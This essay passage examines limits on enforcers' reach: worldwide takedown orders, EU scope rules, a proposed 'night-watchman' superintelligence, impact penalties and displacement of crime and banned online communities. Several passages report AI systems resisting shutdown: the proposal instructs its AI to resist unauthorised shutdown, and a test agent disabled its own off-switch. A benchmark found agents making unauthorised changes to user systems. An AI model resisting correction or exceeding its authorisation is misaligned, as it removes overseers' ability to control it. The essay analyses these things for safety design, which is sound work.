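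The two dissenters doubted that the order worked, since customers could still find Datalink through other search engines, links or email. McMillan's *The New Frontier of Jurisdiction* notes that they also mentioned possible concerns about comity but did not pursue them. The majority left Google free to seek a change to the order if obeying it would break another country's law. Google then obtained an American ruling that US law did not oblige it to remove the sites, but a Canadian court refused to amend the order because US law did not forbid removing them either. Under this test, foreign law limits a worldwide order only when it requires a platform to keep material up, which is rare.

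An Australian court reached nearly the opposite result in 2024. After a man stabbed a bishop during a sermon in Sydney, the country's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, ordered X to take "all reasonable steps" to remove 65 posts containing a video of the attack. X blocked the posts for users with Australian internet addresses. The Commissioner wanted them hidden from everyone, because Australians using virtual private networks (VPNs) could still watch the video.

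In *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024), Justice Geoffrey Kennett of the Federal Court of Australia agreed with part of the Commissioner's argument. The statute defines removal as making material inaccessible to users in Australia, and he took that to include people using VPNs. But he thought a worldwide ban went beyond what was reasonable to require. In his view, it would have let an Australian official decide what people everywhere could see on social media, which clearly conflicted with comity, and Parliament had not plainly given her that power. Experts for both sides agreed that an American court would not enforce the order.

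Kennett was deciding only whether to extend a temporary injunction. The Commissioner dropped the case that June, as UTS's *A win and a loss for X* (2024) reports, so no court gave a final answer. Some other platforms had already deleted the video entirely when the Commissioner approached them, so Kennett's ruling protected foreign users of X from an Australian order but could not help users of those platforms.

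Worldwide orders are still fairly rare. The Stanford essay names Brazil as the most prominent recent source and notes that some lower courts in India have issued them too. Defenders of territorial limits can therefore point out that courts commonly keep their orders local, but courts depart from this practice when they think a local order would fail.

### Geoblocking and its leaks

When large platforms know that material is illegal in one country, they typically geoblock it, hiding it from users there and leaving it up elsewhere. Legislation or a court ruling sometimes requires this, but more often it is an unspoken convention. Film and music companies had a commercial reason to use the same method, because they license their works country by country.

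While the CNIL case was pending, Google began choosing which country's version of its search engine to show based on the user's apparent location instead of the web address they typed. Someone in Paris could no longer get American results just by typing a different address. But a VPN still defeats this method by routing the connection through a server elsewhere, so a person in Sydney can appear to be in Singapore.

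These leaks occur inside the domain, as when an Australian watches a video that was meant to be hidden under Australian law. They can affect people outside it because they give the enforcer a reason to demand worldwide removal. Whether a territorial limit holds depends partly on how much evasion the enforcer will tolerate. The CJEU's standard of serious discouragement allows some, as did Kennett's reading of "reasonable steps". An AI told to prevent every breach could tolerate none, so a worldwide ban would be the obvious solution. It could try to block VPNs instead, but that burdens people inside the domain. The European Court of Human Rights has held that Russia violated internet users' freedom of expression by trying to keep them from using such tools.

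### Scope rules that reach outward

Courts can hold an enforcer to the domain that legislators have given it, but legislators can enlarge that domain. In *Where EU digital law stops*, Schrepel (2026) examined 34 EU digital laws and extracted 273 rules on whom they cover. Twenty of the laws reach firms with no establishment in the EU, but none of the five dating from between 2000 and 2015 did so.

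Schrepel found eight triggers that can bring a firm under these laws. Establishment in the EU is the most common, with 52 rules, but others include placing a product on the EU market and having users there. The trigger with the longest reach is in the AI Act, which covers a foreign provider or user of an AI system if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". In his example, a Californian company sells résumé-screening software to an employer in Texas and runs it on American servers. If the employer uses the scores to fill a job in its Paris office, the Californian company comes under the Act.

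Twelve of the laws also require foreign firms to keep a representative in the EU who can receive legal papers and answer to the authorities. Some make the representative liable for the firm's breaches. The GDPR introduced the modern version of this requirement in 2016, and the other eleven laws followed from 2021. Because European authorities can pursue the representative within the EU, they can act against a foreign firm without breaching the limit in the *Lotus* judgment.

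The count is good evidence that the EU's domain has grown, though this growth began earlier than the count suggests. The EU's 1995 data protection directive, which predates the laws in Schrepel's count, already covered some foreign firms that used equipment in a member state. The count is weaker evidence of spillover, since a foreign social network that follows EU law for its European users is acting inside the domain. The count also doesn't measure how often authorities enforce the rules, and firms may resist regulators, as the web forum 4chan did when it went to an American court over demands from Ofcom, the British regulator. Some of the rules limit the laws' reach, and the largest group, 72 of the 273, excludes purposes such as research, national security and purely personal use.

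The AI Act's output rule is different because a customer's decision can bring a firm under it. The Californian company may not know about the job in Paris. To be safe, it can forbid its customers to use the scores in Europe, or build the product to EU standards for everyone. The second choice would be spillover caused by how legislators drew the boundary.

### Which limits an AI enforcer could apply to itself

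An AI could adopt the first step of the American presumption almost unchanged, treating its instructions as confined to its domain unless they clearly extended to conduct elsewhere. This would help with vague instructions but not with wrong ones, such as those rights holders gave Content ID.

The targeting test should also be fairly easy to automate, since it depends mostly on observable facts such as currencies and delivery options. The *Lotus* ban on using power abroad would be harder to automate, because an AI acting through a network may be in several places at once. If a system in Canberra is to delete a post from a server in California, its designers would need to decide beforehand whether the deletion counts as acting in Australia or in the United States.

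The effects doctrine would be a risky rule to give a capable system. Human officials can trace only the larger consequences of foreign conduct. A system that forecast well could connect small changes inside its domain to a great many acts outside it, and treat each act as grounds for intervention. Designers who want to contain the system would do better to define its domain by where conduct takes place, as the *Abitron* majority did, although some harm arriving from outside would then go unpunished.

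Comity is much harder to leave to the enforcer, because it requires someone to weigh the enforcer's success against the interests of people it does not serve. In the French and Australian cases, regulators asked for worldwide reach and judges outside the agency refused. In *Equustek*, Canadian courts approved worldwide reach to make earlier court orders effective. Three cases are weak evidence, and the Canadian order survived two appeals. Still, an enforcer will probably notice its own failures more readily than the burdens it places on outsiders.

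Judges also have reasons for restraint that a powerful AI might lack. They worry that foreign courts will retaliate, and, like Kennett, they hesitate to make orders that other countries will not enforce. An AI with no rivals and its own means of enforcement would lack both reasons unless its builders gave it others.

One substitute would be a second AI that rules on the limits of the first. It would need the power to block the enforcer's actions, and the enforcer would have to be unable to alter it. If the two were copies of one model, they might misread the boundary in the same way. A human court would avoid that problem, but the enforcer would have to wait for its ruling in doubtful cases and would lose much of the speed that made it attractive.

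## The view that an AI can be built to enforce only a short list of rules

Courts usually limit an enforcer's reach only after someone objects to it. Some AI researchers would rather set the limit in advance, by building a very powerful system that enforces a few rules and leaves everything else alone. Whether this would work depends on how short the list of rules can be, and on whether enforcing only those rules still changes how people behave in matters the rules don't cover.

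### The night-watchman proposal

The fullest account is *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, an online essay from 2025. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. The author works on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. The essay assumes that alignment has mostly succeeded but that the world is still dangerous. Countries might race to build the first superintelligence, a country losing that race might start a nuclear war, and small groups might make biological weapons. Two other researchers, Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple, were considering a very similar idea under almost the same name in 2022.

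The name comes from the night-watchman state, an idea that the philosopher Robert Nozick popularised. Such a state is the smallest possible government, which protects people from violence and theft and stops armed rivals from taking away its power to do so. The essay applies the idea to relations between countries. A superhuman AI, perhaps created under a treaty between the United States and China, would stop invasions, genocides and large bioterror attacks, and leave ordinary murders to national police. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the AI would tell Russia that the invasion could not succeed. If Russia went ahead, the AI would destroy Russia's weapons without injuring anyone.

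The AI would monitor the world only as closely as its duties required. The major powers would write down these duties beforehand and check that developers had trained the AI on the agreed text. A panel of people or AIs could settle unclear cases, or the AI could predict what such a panel would agree. The major powers would all have to agree to change the duties or retire the AI.

The author's main argument for such a narrow role is that it leaves the future open. The AI would not decide how to divide up the universe because "to a first approximation, it just keeps the peace". Humanity could settle the larger questions later, when it was safer and had better advice.

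### What each duty reaches

The essay's full list of duties goes well beyond stopping attacks.

| Duty | Whose conduct it governs | What else it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Stop invasions, genocide and bioterror | Armies and weapon makers | Bargains that used to depend on the threat of war |
| Watch for threats | Anyone whose work could resemble a threat | Lawful research that looks suspicious |
| Stop rival superintelligences | Every developer of very advanced AI | How good AI can become at medicine, science or business |
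| Protect itself | Anyone trying to switch it off or change its aims | Whether a dissatisfied country can leave the arrangement |
| Stop premature claims to space | Governments and firms that send out probes | Who may own what, and when |
| Stop permanent entrenchment | Governments that use AI to stay in power | Domestic politics |
| Stop underhanded negotiation | Diplomats, on any subject | Which kinds of pressure count as fair |

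The AI's duties put most of the affected conduct inside its domain, so most of these effects are not spillover. A government whose probes the AI turns back is subject to the AI's authority, just as a foreign firm selling in Paris is subject to EU law. The list of duties therefore counts against the claim that the AI's role is narrow. It also gives the domain more boundaries, so more people will be unsure whether they fall inside it.

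The duty to stop rivals would affect companies with no interest in war. A firm training a very advanced model to design drugs might need the AI's approval, or have to submit to an audit of its training. The author replies that the limit on other systems would rise over time, because the night watchman would keep improving itself. To pay for these improvements, it might earn money in the world economy, which would put it in competition with firms whose work it could inspect.

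The author defends the duty on space with an imaginary treaty in which England agreed in 1700 to give up its claims in Canada in return for the whole galaxy beyond Earth. Nobody should honour that treaty today, because the signatories could not speak for later generations and did not know what they were trading away. A commenter answered that the world would simply ignore such a claim, much as other countries ignored the Treaty of Tordesillas, in which Spain and Portugal divided the lands outside Europe between them. This reply is good while the claimant has no real presence in space, but much weaker once its machines have arrived there. The author admits having no worked-out plan for when space should open to claims.

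The last two duties require the most judgment. The example of entrenchment is authoritarian rule enforced by AI. The night watchman would have to assess a country's elections, press and police to tell whether its government is entrenched or merely popular. The example of extortion is an American threat to publish drawings of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal. Publishing them is legal in the United States and is not violent. If the AI may forbid such threats, it must also decide whether to forbid threats to raise tariffs or cut aid. One commenter objected that most negotiating tactics are underhanded in some sense, since they use leverage to change what the other side does.

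The commenters also disagreed about surveillance. One argued that an AI looking only for self-replicating weapons, such as engineered germs, could search more widely than police do, because its operators could erase everything it learned apart from its official report. Another replied that people would not believe the searches had only this purpose, and that even an honest programme would set a tempting precedent. Erasing the AI's memory would protect secrets, but it would do less for a biologist who dropped a harmless project to be safe because they were unsure what the AI counted as suspicious.

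A shorter list would avoid some of these problems. A commenter who had developed a similar "Guardian AI" idea thought that the simplest version would only stop rival AIs, that it would probably need to stop self-replicating weapons too, and that general peacekeeping would make the idea much more complicated. But without the duties on space and entrenchment, a country could use the enforced peace to gain a permanent advantage by other means.

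An AI built to enforce only a short list of rules might still have broader aims. Another commenter pointed to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated tasks. Good behaviour seems to spread in a similar way. A night watchman would therefore probably have values beyond its job, and governments would doubt its neutrality. The commenter proposed dividing the work, an option the essay also raises. One system would choose an action, a second would check that it was within the limits, and a third would carry it out.

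### What replaces war as a last resort

The most important objection in the comments would apply even if the AI performed only its core duty of stopping invasions. Countries negotiate knowing that war is possible if talks fail, so ruling out war would change the bargains they reach, as in the example of the two villages that share a river. The outcome of every serious dispute would then depend on what happens, in place of war, when the parties cannot agree.

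Suppose two countries dispute an undersea gas field worth 100. The stronger would have an 80% chance of winning a war for it, and fighting would cost each side 20. War is then worth 60 to the stronger country (80 minus 20) and nothing to the weaker one (20 minus 20), so the stronger will reject any deal that gives it less than 60.

Suppose an AI makes war impossible. If the weaker country already holds the field and existing property rights stand, the stronger country gets only what it is willing to pay for. If nobody owns the field and nobody may drill without an agreement, both countries get nothing when talks fail, and they could agree to any division. Someone therefore has to decide who may use the field while the countries disagree.

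The commenter thought that present property rights without war would be a reasonable fallback on Earth. A fallback for space is harder to choose because there are few present rights to preserve. A major power might also refuse to support the AI if the new fallback left it worse off than it expected to be without the AI. The gains from peace might be large enough to make a compromise possible, but the parties would have to negotiate it before switching the AI on. That weakens the argument that a narrow role leaves the big questions for later, since some of them need at least a provisional answer by the time the AI starts.

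One of the essay's suggestions for unclear cases is that the AI might choose what the world powers would agree to in a fair bargain, weighted by their power. This would add to the AI's influence outside its domain, because countries would have a reason to build up whatever it counted as power, whether that was industry, population or computing capacity.

Another commenter compared the plan to the United States acting as world policeman while promising to respect other countries' sovereignty. An AI might make more believable promises, judge more fairly, and refrain from using its surveillance for other purposes. The commenter doubted the first two advantages. Countries can already make strong commitments when they know what they want to commit to, and powerful countries have rarely deferred to impartial judges even when such judges were available. Limiting how surveillance is used could matter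 a good deal for containment, though it would not stop bargains from changing.

### Whether a narrow role would stay narrow

A list that is short at the start may grow. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, sets out what it would take for a superintelligent authority to count as bounded:

- It is far more capable than any human institution and has a defined role in government.
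- A constitution limits it to a specified domain.
- National and local institutions keep full authority over everything else.
- Human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve it.
- It needs reauthorisation at regular intervals.

The night watchman meets the first condition and is meant to meet the next two, but it differs most on the last. The AI's authority would presumably lapse under Rost's rule if governments failed to renew it, whereas the essay's rule continues that authority until the major powers agree to end it, so a single power that benefits could keep it in place. The essay's proposal also includes instructing the AI to resist any attempt to shut it down outside the agreed procedure.

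Rost describes three ways in which such an authority could exceed its limits, none of which requires the AI to malfunction. Legislatures may see how well it performs and give it more work, each time by a proper vote. In a crisis, it may act beyond its mandate and receive approval afterwards because the action succeeded. And since problems overlap, an AI that is good at spotting connections will find reasons to treat neighbouring matters as part of its mandate. Rost suggests a remedy for each: a constitution that is hard to amend, crisis rules written in advance, and an independent body to decide where the mandate ends.

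An EU warning system shows how weak such a check can be. National parliaments have eight weeks to object that a draft EU law concerns something countries should handle themselves. If the objections reach a third of the votes, the European Commission must review the draft, but it can still keep it. Objections first reached that threshold in 2012, when twelve parliaments objected to a draft law on the right to strike. The Commission withdrew the draft but said it did so because the draft lacked support among governments.

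Rost tests the idea of a bounded superintelligence on six dimensions and finds structural failures in four. He thinks better institutions might fix two of them, the growth of the mandate and the danger of relying on a single system. The other two are harder to fix, because people could not judge the AI's reasons if they could not follow them, and could not really contest the decisions of something so much more capable. The point about contesting decisions draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree whenever someone has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that power goes unused. This suggests that the AI could also affect behaviour outside its domain, because people may try not to displease an AI that could harm them, whatever its instructions say.

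These conclusions draw on political theory and comparisons with human institutions, and they depend on the assumption that the AI exceeds its overseers at almost everything. Rost considers the objection that this assumption makes failure inevitable by definition, and replies that the same tests give mixed results for central banks, emergency powers and sentencing software. The account of how mandates grow is more secure because it describes things that legislatures and agencies already do.

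### Many local AIs instead of one

Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, and Caroline Green of Oxford propose nearly the opposite design in the University of Oxford's *6-Pack of Care* (2025), a recorded conversation. According to The Living Library's *Civic AI*, the plan is to build many small systems that a community can own, inspect, correct and switch off. Tang and Green call each one a *kami*, after the local spirits of Japanese tradition. A kami that looked after a river would have no role in managing the forest.

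The AI described on a University of Oxford project page differs most sharply from the night watchman over shutdown. It would put the health of a community's relationships ahead of its own survival. A community could end the arrangement without asking any major power.

Local systems would still affect outsiders. If a river's AI limits how much water farmers upstream may take, farmers downstream have more to use. Some of this outside influence is deliberate. In a conversation published by archive.tw (2026), Tang says that these bounded systems learn to be good at "bridging across communities", which means changing how one community deals with another. The main protections for outsiders are that each system has little power and that other communities can refuse its help.

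That weakness is also why kami could not replace a night watchman. If one community were building a biological weapon, a neighbouring community's kami would have no authority to stop it. Giving it that authority, or letting several kami impose an embargo together, would again raise the question of how far an enforcer's authority may extend.

### Penalising side effects

A third approach leaves the list of forbidden acts alone and changes how the AI weighs its options. It comes from reinforcement learning, in which software learns to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. A designer who rewards a robot for crossing a room may forget to mention the vase in its path. Since nobody can list every possible vase, researchers began in the 2010s to look for a general penalty on changing the world. Most versions have the form

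*total = r − λ · d(s, b)*

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the state of the world after the AI acts, and *b* is the baseline state it is compared with, such as the world in which the AI did nothing. The function *d* measures how much *s* and *b* differ, and the weight *λ* sets the penalty for each unit of difference.

Suppose an AI earns a reward for stopping an army at a border. It can disable the army's fuel pumps or cut off the whole country's electricity, and cutting off the electricity is slightly more likely to work. The table measures change by how many facts on a long list differ from the baseline.

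| Action | Reward | Change | Total if λ = 0 | Total if λ = 1 | Total if λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disable the fuel pumps | 10 | 4 | 10 | 6 | −2 |
| Cut off the electricity | 11 | 40 | 11 | −29 | −109 |

Without a penalty, the AI blacks out the country for one extra point of reward. With a penalty weight of 1 it chooses the pumps, and with a weight of 3 it lets the invasion happen. Any weight between about 0.03 and 2.5 gives the sensible result in this example, but Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) warned in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* that the useful range might be much narrower in practice. A designer who started with a high weight and lowered it step by step could pass straight from an AI that does nothing to a dangerous one.

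Researchers have also disagreed about how to measure change. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested tracking millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices in Shanghai, so that an AI could not take over the world without disturbing some of them. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, counted how many possible future states an action puts out of reach. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave the AI a set of extra goals and penalised any change in how well it could achieve them. They called this attainable utility preservation:

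*penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|*

*Qᵢ(s, a)* is the best score the AI could expect on extra goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. If blowing up a bridge would cut the AI's best score for crossing the river from 8 to 3, that goal would add 5 to the penalty. An action that raised the score from 8 to 12 would add 4.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five tiny grid worlds. The full version avoided the unwanted side effect in all of them, even though the extra goals were random, and as few as five goals could be enough. Penalising gains as well as losses was important. A version that penalised only losses disabled its own off-switch, because staying on made it better able to achieve its goals and that gain carried no penalty.

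This makes the method a poor fit for a night watchman, which has to resist unauthorised shutdown and keep increasing its own abilities, both of which the penalty discourages. The penalty also protects the wrong party because, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out, it preserves the AI's own options. An enforcer could take away many of other people's choices and incur little penalty if its own stayed the same.

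### What the baseline decides

An enforcer's baseline largely determines which outside effects count. The simplest baseline is the world as it was when the AI started. Krakovna and colleagues tried this in a simulated sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi cannot be undone, so the AI took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it. A peacekeeping AI with this baseline would have a reason to block peaceful changes too, such as two countries choosing to merge.

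Comparing the world with what would have happened if the AI had never acted avoids that problem but creates another. In a second test, the AI earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without its help, so keeping it intact counted as a continuing change. The AI collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. An AI peacekeeper could likewise collect a reward for stopping an invasion and then let the country fall. Designers could instead reward it for every day of peace, but Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, note that continuing rewards give a system a reason to prevent its own shutdown.

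Turner and colleagues therefore compared each action with doing nothing at that one step. The AI is penalized once for rescuing the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. In a simulation that includes people, this comparison can also count their reactions to an action.

The penalty misses what people do because they expect the AI to act. Suppose a government cancels an invasion because it knows the night watchman AI would stop it. The AI has done nothing, so its penalty is zero. The government would have been just as afraid if the AI had stayed idle for one more step, so the baseline already includes that fear. The essay's author expects the AI to keep the peace mostly by warning, so the penalty would miss much of the AI's influence. It would also miss the changed bargain over the gas field.

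Armstrong and Levinstein use a different baseline that does count these effects. They compare the world with one in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. Lindner and colleagues note in a footnote that the baselines differ because an AI's mere presence can influence its surroundings, even when it does nothing. But an enforcer with Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline would be penalised for deterring wars, even though that is its job.

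Armstrong and Levinstein saw the difficulty and proposed hiding the AI in a sealed box so that people could not tell whether it was running. Any effect would then come from its decisions instead of its existence. That might suit an AI that gives occasional advice, but a secret enforcer could only block attacks, not deter them. They also warned that news that the AI had done anything at all might spread and alter economic policy, philosophy and the future of AI itself. In that case no weight would be safe, because the AI would either do nothing or have a large impact. This argument is not a proof, but it is especially strong for an enforcer that everyone knows about.

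Their most promising suggestion was to exempt the result the designer wants from the penalty. In one example, an AI gives stock market advice, and its designers ask for the world in which it makes them rich to resemble one in which they got rich by luck. Similarly, the world in which a night watchman keeps the peace could be required to resemble one in which peace lasted for some other reason. The penalty would then ignore the changes that any lasting peace would bring, including new bargains over gas fields, and count only what the AI added. This seems a fairer standard of containment than requiring no outside effect at all. But the method works best when success without the AI is reasonably likely, and an AI would struggle to describe a peaceful world that nobody has seen.

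Doing nothing can also become dangerous as people come to rely on the AI. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car on a highway, which will probably crash if it stops steering. After decades of enforced peace, countries might have disbanded their armies, and a night watchman that stopped working could leave them defenceless. If doing nothing at a given step would lead to war, and that war were used as the baseline, the AI would not be penalised for damage that the war would have caused anyway.

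### What followed

Side-effect penalties have not become a standard way to limit powerful AI. Naiff and Goel (2023) reviewed the field in *Low-impact agency* and found that low impact remained hard to define formally. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that existing measures are hard to apply in practice because they require observing the state of the world, and advanced agents work in places too open-ended to observe fully. Researchers still use newer forms of the idea. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) have several weaker overseers score a language-model agent's options against a cautious default, and adjust the weight during use according to how often things go wrong.

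Other recent work replaces the baseline with a list of permitted changes, which is closer to the night watchman's written duties. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer versions have since replaced. It gave them 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and recorded every change that the user had not authorised. The 11 models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, with rates for individual models ranging from 5.5% to 25.9%. For instance, a model asked to reply to a customer about an outage might also comment on the company's internal ticket.

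The models did worst on ambiguous requests. Their instructions told them to ask a question in such cases, but 38.8% of the time they went ahead and changed something. These were small office errors, and the benchmark did not measure harm, but a night watchman would face much graver ambiguities. One commenter on the essay asked what it should do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people, and an AI that guessed the answer would be setting the limits of its own authority.

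In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 648 tasks, each with a tempting shortcut that the user had not authorised. Staying within the limits was usually possible, since for 86% of the tasks at least one run finished the job without overstepping.

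## The view that enforcement moves forbidden conduct elsewhere

People who hold the fourth view argue that an enforcer changes what people can do in one place but not what they want to do, so those who want to break the rule will go where it does not apply. If nobody gives up the forbidden conduct, a strict enforcer only moves it from its own domain into neighbouring ones. The enforcer may not detect this, because a count of breaches inside its domain falls by the same amount whether offenders stop or move.

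Most criminologists once held much the same view, according to Clarke and Weisburd's *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* (1994). They thought that offenders' motives determined how much crime there was, and that better locks or more patrols could change only its pattern. Researchers have since tested the idea on street crime, online communities and companies, with mixed results.

### Crime around a policed street corner

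Displacement occurs when a thwarted burglar goes to another street, waits for another night, picks a different kind of target, changes methods or switches to another crime, such as cheque fraud. Clarke and Weisburd drew attention to the reverse, which they named *diffusion of benefits*. This is the criminologists' version of spillover, in which crime also falls in places, at times or among offences that nobody targeted.

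To find out which has happened, researchers compare the policed area with the streets around it, known as a buffer zone or catchment area, and with a similar area further away. Suppose each of the three areas has 100 crimes a year. After extra patrols begin, the policed area has 70 and the distant area still has 100. If the buffer zone rises to 110, a third of the prevented crime seems to have moved there, and the net reduction is 20 crimes. If the buffer zone falls to 90, the patrols prevented 40 crimes, including 10 in streets they didn't cover.

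In Jersey City, Weisburd and colleagues applied this method to places known for drug dealing and prostitution. Police worked intensively in the target sites but not in the catchment areas, and researchers made more than 6,000 observations of 20 minutes each across both. Crime did not simply move nearby, and diffusion was the more likely outcome.

Later reviews mostly agree. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) covered 65 studies of policing concentrated on the few small places where crime clusters. Of 78 tests, 62 showed noteworthy reductions in crime or disorder, and benefits were more likely to spread to the surrounding streets than crime was to move there. There were exceptions, including a study by Blattman and colleagues that found modest displacement. *The effects of hot spots policing on violence* (Turchan and Braga,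 2024), a meta-analysis, found no evidence that violence had moved, but it reuses 32 studies from the 2019 review and so adds little independent support. *Disorder policing to reduce crime* (2024) reviewed 56 studies of policing disorder, a related strategy, and also found reductions that spread to nearby areas.

A buffer zone can detect only crime that moves a short distance. Clarke and Weisburd quote the criminologist Pease's warning that if some burglars turned to robbery, some to fraud and some to drug dealing, even total displacement would be hidden by the normal variation in crime rates. Studies can also miss diffusion, in which crime falls beyond the area targeted. When cameras went into some London Underground stations, thefts and robberies fell at nearby stations too. Researchers at the time took this for a coincidence that complicated their comparison, but it may have been diffusion.

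Clarke and Weisburd give two reasons why crime might fall where nobody has increased enforcement. One is that offenders overestimate the risk. A bus company in the north of England put live cameras on two of its 80 double-deckers and dummy cameras on three more, and vandalism fell sharply across the whole fleet. The company had driven a camera bus around local schools, and children did not know how many buses had cameras. At an English university, thefts and vandalism in the car parks fell from 138 to 65 in the year after the university installed a camera, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing notes that they fell just as much in the one car park the camera did not cover.

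The other reason is that crime may come to seem less worth the effort. On a British housing estate, burglars had been breaking into homes to empty coin-fed gas and electricity meters. A programme replaced the meters only in homes that had already been burgled, yet the risk of burglary fell across the estate, apparently because burglars could no longer count on finding a meter with cash in it.

These findings apply only partly to an AI enforcer. A burglar on the next street is still breaking the law and can go to prison, so the policing studies compare heavier and lighter enforcement within a single domain. Someone outside an AI's domain would have nothing to fear from it, and would know this if the boundary were public. The studies therefore probably understate how much conduct would move out of an AI's domain.

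Fixed speed cameras are a closer comparison, because drivers often know exactly where they are. Some brake before the camera and accelerate after it, which traffic researchers call the kangaroo effect. Cameras that measure a car's average speed between two points prevent this between those points, but drivers can still speed up afterwards. Similarly, if an AI told everyone exactly where its domain ended, offenders would know where to go to avoid enforcement.

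### Where banned communities went

People can move more easily online than on the street, and researchers can sometimes follow them. In June 2015 Reddit, a site made up of user-run forums, banned r/fatpeoplehate, where more than 150,000 subscribers shared ridicule of overweight people. That August it banned a racist forum with more than 20,000 subscribers. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) matched each of 25,558 regular posters in the two forums with a Reddit user who had a similar account age, score and posting record. After the bans, 21% of the posters from r/fatpeoplehate stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10% of their matches. For the racist forum, the figures were 19% and 16%.

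The posters who stayed used 81% to 91% fewer hate words relative to their matches, and hate words did not increase significantly in the other Reddit forums they joined. But Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, point out that the earlier analysis included posts in the banned forums, so it could not separate a change in behaviour from the removal of those forums. They excluded such posts when they studied Reddit's ban of about 2,000 forums in June 2020. After that ban, the most committed users wrote 10% more comments elsewhere on Reddit, but they used about 20% fewer slurs and did not recreate the banned forums there, so their hate speech apparently did not move with them.

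Neither study followed users to other sites. Chandrasekharan and colleagues conceded that Reddit had in a sense made its banned users "someone else's problem". They found 1,536 usernames from r/fatpeoplehate on Voat, a copy of Reddit with very little moderation. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023) reports that people who moved to Voat from r/fatpeoplehate and from a forum for the QAnon conspiracy theory generally posted less than they had on Reddit. But an earlier version of the paper shows that their messages were generally much more toxic.

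Voat also had users who had come to talk about games or share jokes, and they are the outsiders at issue in the fourth view. Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues (2025), in *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities*, tracked six of its general-interest forums with software that scores the toxicity of each post from 0 to 1. The average rose from about 0.12 in late 2015 to more than 0.24 by mid-2018, then levelled off, while the matching Reddit forums stayed roughly stable. Few newcomers became central figures, and they seem to have changed the forums by sheer numbers. The six Reddit forums had 158 times as much activity as their Voat counterparts, so a small fraction of Reddit's users was enough to overwhelm Voat.

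This is the best evidence that enforcement on one platform can make another worse, but it is descriptive. Tomašević and colleagues could not tell people displaced from Reddit from people who found Voat on their own, and Voat's lax moderation might have led to the same result without any bans. The difference in toxicity also varied by topic. Over the whole period, Voat's humour forum was 1.8 times as toxic as Reddit's, while the two technology forums were almost equally toxic.

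Some communities built their own websites instead. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020), Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues studied r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, a forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. They compared the 120 days before Reddit restricted or banned each forum with the 120 days after, counting posts on the new sites. Daily posts fell by 55% in the Trump community and 73% in the incel community, and fewer new people joined.

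The average user on the new sites posted more than before, but only because the keenest members had moved. Among people with the same username in both places, activity fell, and the most active quarter posted only about a quarter as much as they had on Reddit. Displacement was therefore far from complete. But the Trump supporters became more hostile. Among posts that mentioned their favourite targets, such as Democrats, the toxic share rose by 0.9 percentage points, or 42% of its earlier level. The incels showed no significant change.

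The removal of Parler, a social network popular with the American far right, had a different result. Amazon stopped hosting it on January 11, 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) compared Parler's users with similar people who used other fringe sites, using panels of people who had agreed to let the Nielsen Company record their internet use. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the chance that a Parler user was active on a given day.

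| Device | On Parler | On other fringe sites |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop | −7.4 | +10.9 |
| Mobile | −17.6 | +15.9 |

The gains elsewhere roughly cancelled the losses, and the net effect was not statistically significant. One likely reason is that Gab, Rumble and Telegram already offered much the same material, whereas the Reddit communities had to attract people to new sites. The studies also measured different things, since the Nielsen panels recorded reading as well as posting, and people can keep reading extremist material without an audience.

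People who want to be seen lose more by moving. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) reports the finding in its title. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) studied people who joined Gettr, a fringe alternative to Twitter, and found that those banned from Twitter could still profit from their supporters on Gettr. But it suggests that far-right users valued Twitter partly because they could confront their opponents there, which they cannot do on a site where everyone agrees.

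### From hateful posts to attacks

Moderation might also push hatred off the internet and into violence. One test is Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which threatened large platforms with fines if they failed to remove hateful posts, in some cases within 24 hours. In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024) found that posts became less hateful and that people used the moderated platforms more, so users did not leave them in large numbers. In an earlier version (2023), they estimated that the toxicity of far-right users' tweets about refugees fell by 4%.

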